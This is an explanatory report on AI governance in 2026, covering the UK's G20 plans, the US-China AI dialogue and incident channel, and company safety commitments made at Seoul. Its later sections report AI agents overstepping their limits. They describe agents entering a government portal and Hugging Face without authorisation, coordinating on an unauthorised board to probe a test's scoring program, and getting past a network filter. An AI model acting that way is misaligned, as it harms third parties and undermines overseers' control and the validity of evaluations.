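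Burnham's four guardrails, as published, do not specify what happens when a developer fails to meet them. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they do not require a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. They also would not give any government the power to stop a training run.

The wording may reflect how quickly he and his advisers produced it. One person involved in the preparations told Politico that they were still working on the four principles over the weekend before the Monday hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs an all-party parliamentary group on AI, told a conference that the principles needed much more work.

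### Why Burnham puts an agreement before a law

When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. His government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will let ministers add further requirements, but he accepted that this bill does not fully address the problems AI poses.

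There is a reasonable case for this order. Companies train most frontier models outside Britain, so a British law would reach those companies mainly through their British customers. A company that disliked the law could release its models in Britain late or not at all. Companies that operate in many countries would also find one set of reporting rules easier to follow than several. A British ban on self-improving systems, for instance, would not protect Britain from such a system built in California or Hangzhou.

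In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill with duties that increase with the risk a system poses, stronger independent oversight and greater transparency. The government responded on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told MPs about a tipping point. He had already acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, Cyprus Mail reported.

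The committee's proposal only partly overlaps with the compact, which deals with frontier models and the companies that build them. The committee was concerned with human rights and wanted rules for many kinds of system. An agreement on recursive self-improvement would not help a person whose benefits claim fails because of a faulty algorithm, so much of the committee's case for a law would remain even after an agreement in Manchester.

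Even for frontier models, Britain could both pass its own law and pursue a G20 agreement. Parliament could require developers that sell to British customers to report incidents and admit independent evaluators, and ministers could amend the rules after a G20 agreement. If Britain waits for the G20, a government that blocks the agreement also delays the British law. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that powerful models had been largely hypothetical when Labour made its promise in 2024 but no longer were.

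Some Labour MPs want to go much further than Burnham, who has not said that his compact would be binding. Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to cause serious damage to British security. It would also let ministers restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one had no government support. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a multinational treaty instead.

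### The chances of an agreement in Manchester

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Those two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, and either can block a joint text because the G20 works by consensus.

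British officials have an alternative in mind. One senior figure told Politico that Britain had to build something close to a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on stricter terms than the full G20, share test results, and make access to its members' markets depend on independent evaluation. But it would have no direct control over how American or Chinese companies develop models at home, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

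According to the same report, some people in the British government expect to work in two stages. They would start with technical standards, many already under discussion or in development, that AI companies could largely monitor themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

The first stage has a fair chance. Six American companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord, and in November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws on testing and independent evaluation. Trump has also softened his tone on guardrails since the midterm elections. On 4 December executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented a set of principles for AI. The National reported that the principles would have developers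 share responsibility for foreseeable harms but were not designed as a basis for regulation. Companies that sign up to such principles may still resist an inspector.

The standards for the first stage are not ready either. Burnham promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami later in December, but on 2 December Business Quarter still described them as forthcoming. Andrew Strait, who had criticised the term "frontier model" in 2023 and later led the institute's work on societal resilience, thought that full standards would take years. The institute can publish a list of discussion topics by the deadline, but that would give the G20 much less to agree on.

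The Miami summit is unlikely to settle much. Officials do not expect a separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate the meeting because Trump has invited Russia. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expects no more than a speech from Burnham there. Negotiators usually set a summit's aims at meetings in December or January and again in March. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards.

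Politico compared his plan with that of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used it to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown was dealing with governments whose banks had just failed. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global AI governance might also need a crisis first, citing Chernobyl and the 2008 crash as precedents. Cooper wanted governments to act before one happened. The attacks of 2026 have so far been much smaller than either precedent, and it is unclear whether they have frightened enough governments into acting.

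The G20's own record is more encouraging. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on governing AI. But diplomats tend to keep such language out of joint texts even when their governments are competing hard, and the documents predate Trump's second term.

Britain has yet to make clear what it wants from the United States and China, the two governments it most needs. A Labour MP told Politico that neither had any idea what Britain wanted at the G20. China's position is especially awkward for Burnham because in November his own cyber security agency warned of an AI-powered attack on critical British infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out.

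## China and its talks with the United States

The United States and China were already discussing AI while Andy Burnham was drawing up his plan for the G20. Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. At their second meeting, in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any rules for the channel.

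### What China asks for

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, but it did not join the testing agreement at Bletchley or endorse the ministers' statement in Seoul. It has been more willing to sign general principles than plans to share test data.

One of those principles is that all countries should benefit from AI. In November 2026, China hosted the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen. Xi urged the other leaders there to keep trade and technology development open. According to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report, he and other Asian leaders want countries to share AI fairly and to regulate it for the sake of financial stability, cybersecurity and equitable growth. Vice-President Han Zheng had called for a "people-centered approach" at the United Nations in September.

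Fair sharing would help poorer countries, but it also suits China. Chinese developers release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some foreign firms already use Chinese models. The principle also supports China's case against American export controls on advanced chips.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad, and the new rules restrict this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. China has some leverage because American manufacturers need its rare earths and other minerals.

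Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, defends the controls as a safety measure. He argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, fair sharing would increase the risk. China could reply that an American lead does not make American models safe. The incidents of 2026 partly support that reply.

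Beijing was also suspicious when Dario Amodei and other American executives called in September for slower AI development. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump had said that the same warnings served China. These claims about who would gain contradict each other, although each government could reasonably fear that the other would cheat.

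### Safety testing inside China

China has stronger legal powers over its AI companies than the United States has over American ones. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recently began requiring safety tests, controls on how models behave, and records that let officials trace a model. Companies must also protect their systems against security flaws and loss of control. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, describe these rules in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026).

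They note that China has no specialised central body for AI safety comparable to the American testing institute, now called CAISI. The internet regulator shares oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and others. Some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the people who have it work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models, inspect its internal records or make it change anything.

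A foreign government discussing AI with China therefore has to deal with several ministries. When British officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired it and China's economic planners attended, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). China's choice of an arms control official suggests it treats such talks at least partly as a security matter.

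Officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission have visited Chinese AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI are working on a framework for such decisions. A developer would put each model in one of three zones:

- *Green*: it is safe to publish the model in full.
- *Yellow*: the developer releases the model in stages, gives approved researchers controlled access, or keeps it on its own servers while testers assess the risk of publishing the weights.
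- *Red*: the developer suspends publication until a review is complete.

Lee and Hedlin consider this a possible template. It is especially relevant to open-weight models, because developers can see much less of how people use them after release.

### From one meeting in 2024 to a standing dialogue

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Each government published its own account afterwards, and neither announced a concrete result. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the talks as a "setting up the table" meeting.

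Xi raised the subject again when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He listed AI among possible areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded.

Trump agreed to new talks on AI when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the agreement on 19 May and called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the rapid spread of powerful systems had made both governments more worried about misuse. The timing supports this, since Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos only a month earlier, but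 neither government has said Mythos was the reason.

By September the official talks had not resumed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without holding any (Xiao, 2026). Her article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, appeared three weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington.

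### Two texts for one agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed China took the same position. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) described Xi's tone as more measured than Trump's.

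The two governments did not publish a joint text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American version, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version and lists AI seventh of eight items.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
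| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts otherwise match almost word for word, so officials had probably negotiated a common version and changed the name. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's list does not mention this agreement. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which is polite but falls short of adopting the term (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

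The difference in names is harmless as long as Trump's officials use "SI" for all AI, as they do now. It could matter if a later administration used the term as researchers do, because existing systems might not count as superintelligent and few incidents would then qualify for a warning. The Diplomat observed in 2025 that several informal deals between the two countries fell apart that year because the two sides disagreed about what the deals contained. A single signed definition would remove this risk.

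Separately, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel, although a serious cyberattack could fall under both.

### What Bessent and Trump added in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

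China has stayed out of cooperation on testing at the summits, so such an exchange would be a real gain. But Bessent spoke of testing methods, which a government can explain without revealing its results. China's September text does not mention testing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control superintelligence and would not allow them.

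Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule would cover even a single drone choosing a target, while the second would cover only large operations and let each military decide what counts as large. Bessent also did not say what the human would have to do, and someone who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved only in a weak sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

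The Chinese accounts are more general. Global Times, citing the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Bessent is therefore the main source for the military understanding, which would be safer to rely on once Beijing has confirmed it in similar words.

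It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times had guessed that the phrase referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered farm exports and Iran. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of officials or said that the incident channel is working.

### What an incident channel needs

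According to Berkowitz, some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison is only partly useful, because a government generally knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a private company's AI agent has done. Lee and Hedlin argue that this is the plan's main weakness, because American and Chinese companies do not currently give their governments the information that the governments would need to pass on.

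Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's network during a test. ChinaTechNews reports that something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Four things would have to happen for Beijing to receive a useful warning.

To notice an attack by its agents, a company would have to record what they do and have people or software check the records. The six companies in the White House Accord have promised such monitoring, and the Chinese rules require records that help officials trace a model. Neither measure helps much when a stranger is running an open-weight model on a private server, and the victim would probably discover that attack first.

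No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal proposals, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Accord does not require companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. Companies may also hesitate to report problems voluntarily after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline in June. In China, the government can demand the information, but so many agencies are involved that the information may be slow to reach an official who understands it.

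**The government decides that the incident is serious enough.** Berkowitz pointed out that nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. A break-in that damages nothing could still be dangerous if the victim mistakes it for an attack by a foreign state. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, where Xiao works, has published a warning that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Any unauthorised entry by one country's AI system into the other's government or military networks would therefore be a better threshold than the amount of damage, which the governments would use for an industrial accident. Such a rule is also much easier to write than the risk thresholds that ministers failed to produce after Seoul.

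**The other government checks the warning.** Beijing would want to confirm that the break-in was an accident, since a state could disguise a deliberate attack as one. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, but these might expose the company's secrets and the weaknesses of its safeguards. An independent examiner could read them and report the essentials, but neither country has an obvious candidate. In the United States, CAISI has a small budget, and Lee and Hedlin question whether any agency would have enough computing power for its own tests. In China, the experts at private institutes have no right to see the logs.

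Lee and Hedlin want the US government to make testing of frontier models mandatory and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors. They want China to give each agency a clear task, with the internet regulator setting the rules on reporting and technical bodies validating the tests. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make the US government unlikely to adopt their proposals soon.

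The channel could still be somewhat useful before then. Governments also learn of incidents from victims, intelligence agencies and the press, and if one government sent the other an unverified message such as "this was not us, and we are investigating", it might hold off retaliation for a few hours. Without the laws, the channel can cover fewer incidents, and less quickly, but the two governments can still agree on a threshold and a contact point.

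### How this route compares with the summits

The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most of the places where people train frontier models. They also need only each other's consent, whereas the New Delhi declaration had to suit 87 countries. The September texts are three sentences long, yet they provide for a direct way to warn another government about an incident, something no summit declaration has created. The two leaders also meet more often than the summits take place. Their fourth meeting is due at the G20 in Miami later in December, six months before the Geneva summit.

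Cooperation on AI is tied to the two countries' other disputes. In Shenzhen it shared the agenda with tariffs, farm exports and chips, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump leaves office in January 2029. Declarations from the international AI summits are also not binding, but they remain in place when two signatories have a dispute over, for example, gallium.

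Other countries have no part in the arrangement. Australia, whose government portal the OpenAI agent entered, would receive no warning, because the channel carries messages only between Washington and Beijing. Kenya or France would not know what the two governments had decided to treat as serious. Scientists and campaign groups, who had at least a few places at Bletchley, have no visible role. Third countries can arrange their own talks, as Britain did with China in May, but a separate channel for every pair of governments would soon become unmanageable, since 20 countries would need 190 channels.

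Burnham's compact could help with this by giving the G20 a common definition of an incident and a common deadline for reporting it. The United States and China might accept such a definition more easily if they had already tried one out between themselves. They might equally decide that they have dealt with the matter and that the other members can only ask for more. Each has promised to support the other's hosting of APEC or the G20 this year, but the promise does not cover the British G20 presidency in 2027.

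All three governments now say they want humans to stay in control of AI, but Burnham is the only one of their leaders who has asked for this at every level of development. Negotiators could easily put the phrase "human control" in a G20 text, but companies in California or Hangzhou would still not know whether they may let a model design its successor.

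## The companies' safety commitments made at Seoul

Companies have mostly decided for themselves which models are too dangerous to build. In May 2024, 16 of them promised the British and South Korean governments that they would follow a published procedure when making these decisions. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough, a commitment that appears in no other text from the summits.

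### What the companies promised

The first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined later. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

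The full text, which AGORA reproduces, has three intended outcomes:

- *Companies manage severe risks.* They assess a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds of intolerable risk, explain which safeguards will keep a model below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
- *Companies are accountable.* They assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to this work, and keep their internal rules under review.
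- *Outsiders can see what companies do.* Companies publish how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They share more with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.

By the Paris summit, each company was to publish a safety framework demonstrating this. The 16 also promised to follow current best practice in other areas, including protecting unreleased models from theft, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do.

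The strictest promise applies once a model reaches a threshold. The company may then develop it further or release it only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all. In its press release, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also accepted this, and named Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

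### Who sets the thresholds

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted actors, including the government of the country where it is headquartered, but only "as appropriate". Its thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant international agreement that this government has joined. The obvious agreement would have been the shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul, but the ministers never produced them.

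The rule for going ahead with a model is simple to write down:

*R* ≤ *T*,

where *R* is the risk that remains after safeguards and *T* is the threshold. The company estimates *R*, chooses the safeguards and sets *T*. If a model fails the test, the company can improve the safeguards or hold the model back, but it can also raise *T* or find a more favourable way to estimate *R*. The main protection against this is publicity. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of situations it would find intolerable, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed the line.

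### How many companies published a framework

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the frameworks. A version apparently compiled soon after the Paris summit includes 11 from the 20 signatories, counting a draft by xAI. By December 2025 METR had added only NVIDIA's, bringing the total to 12. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

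Ten of the original 16 companies had published something in the early 2025 list, and the same ten had in the December list. The six without a full framework included both companies that the British press release had named.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published a document. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

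No complete count of signatories with published frameworks seems to exist for late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent partial count, covering nine companies with evidence up to 3 June. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul, and two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The promise to publish is therefore *weakened*.

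Mistral defends itself by pointing out that its models are open-weight. It told Axios that businesses decide how to adapt such a model and can build in the safety controls they need, and that it would also be risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Customers can add controls, but others can leave them out, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, so assessing it beforehand matters more. Mistral also knew its models were open-weight when it signed the commitments.

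The deadline seems to have had some effect. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by that month, over half of them in 2025. Some companies may also have been preparing for European law, so the Seoul commitments probably do not explain the whole increase.

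### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 published frameworks for nine elements but does not grade them. All 12 describe safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

The Seoul commitments include thresholds, a halt to release and a halt to development. Comparing METR's lists shows that Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. These six companies account for half of the frameworks and fewer than a third of the signatories. Cohere had none of the three.

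A framework can contain an element and still be vague about it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at this more closely. They took 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They then scored each framework from 0% (the subject is missing) to 100% (exemplary) on every criterion. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". A company's total is broadly a weighted average,

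*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is company *i*'s score on criterion *j* and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight.

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These are low marks on a demanding scale, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop its practices. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion:

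*C* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.

The result was 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their scores a great deal by adopting wording that a competitor has already published. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The findings on thresholds are the most relevant to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, so an outsider often could not tell whether a model had exceeded the threshold.

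The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies more broadly, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts review the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averages their grades. In the area covering frameworks, Anthropic received a B- and no other company did better than C+. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A strict panel lowers every company's grade, so the index is most useful for comparing companies.

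| Company | Conditions for halting release (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% | – |
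| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% | – |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | 16% | – |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% | – |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% | – |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% | – |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | – | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | – | F |

The sources mostly agree on the order. The six companies that have conditions for both kinds of halt also have the six highest scores, with Amazon and Microsoft tied. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places between the last two columns. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it sets out concrete ways a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording.

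This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The index sorts frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so the two gradings are not fully independent. SaferAI, which produced the scores, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The two gradings covered different versions of Anthropic's policy, because the company replaced it in February 2026.

### What a framework says and what a company does

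None of these studies can show whether companies follow their frameworks. A company may be more or less careful in private than its documents suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that there are no standardised external audits and little public information, so outsiders must rely on the occasional cases where a company's conduct is visible.

xAI is one such case. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results, although its draft framework had promised to share such results. The Seoul text also includes a promise to report capabilities publicly. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyber skills in xAI's draft, and the final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds.

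On the most charitable reading, xAI was still drafting its policy and had decided that the figures were poor measures of danger. A company may reach that conclusion, but the Seoul commitments require it to explain the change publicly. Changing a threshold just after a model has passed it also looks bad, whatever the reason. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, so the final framework did not abandon them altogether.

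### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 before any of the summits, contained one of the clearest promises to pause. It described levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

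Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do on its own. Anthropic will publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and outside reviewers will examine some of the reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

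Anthropic publicly explained its decision by arguing that if one developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also said that governments now put competitiveness ahead of safety. A board member argued that flexible responses were better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" with a single trigger (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

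Anthropic's main argument depends on the assumptions that its competitors would not slow down if it did, and that the good it does by staying at the frontier outweighs the danger of its own models. Both may be true, but Anthropic earns its revenue from those models, so it is poorly placed to judge the second.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. The commitments let companies revise their approach "given the evolving state of the science", as long as they explain why. Anthropic did explain, but most of its reasons concern competitors and politics. The board member's point comes closest to a scientific reason, because nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities precisely enough to be sure when a model crosses a threshold. On the day Anthropic promised to stop, fifteen other companies made the same promise, partly so that no company would have to act alone.

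Reviewers for the index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework, for instance, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In December 2025, METR had still found conditions for halting in all four companies' frameworks. The findings differ partly because of later revisions and partly because the reviewers and METR differ on how firm a condition must be to count.

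Some companies also measure a model's risk by how much it adds to the risk from models already available, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose, for example, that the world would see 10 serious cyberattacks a year without advanced AI, 15 if either of two companies released its model, and 16 if both did. Each company has promised not to add more than two attacks a year. The first to release would add five, so neither could go first. But if each expects the other to release anyway, each counts only the one attack its own model would add beyond the other's, and both release. There are then six more attacks a year, even though both companies followed their rule.

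In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three attached the condition that several leading companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. The 2024 promise had no such condition. The Future of Life Institute observed that none of the three offered to move first or defined what would trigger a pause.

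### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

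METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The victim was outside OpenAI, but the agents had not been released. This exposed a weakness in the frameworks, because companies put much of their effort into deciding whether a model is safe to release, while a capable agent can do damage during training or testing. The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before deployment, but requires one before and during training only "as appropriate". Earlier in the year, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its staff used a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

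The pauses that followed differed in length and purpose. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and news reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that does not meet stronger controls | It cannot rule out that the model has reached its "Critical" level |
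| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic halts external cyber tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September |
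| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

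### What explains the pauses

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the companies promised at Seoul. OpenAI tested the model, found behaviour it could not reliably control, and did not release it. But the reported explanations for this and the other pauses mention OpenAI's own tests and safeguards, not the Seoul commitments, so the commitments are unlikely to have been the direct cause.

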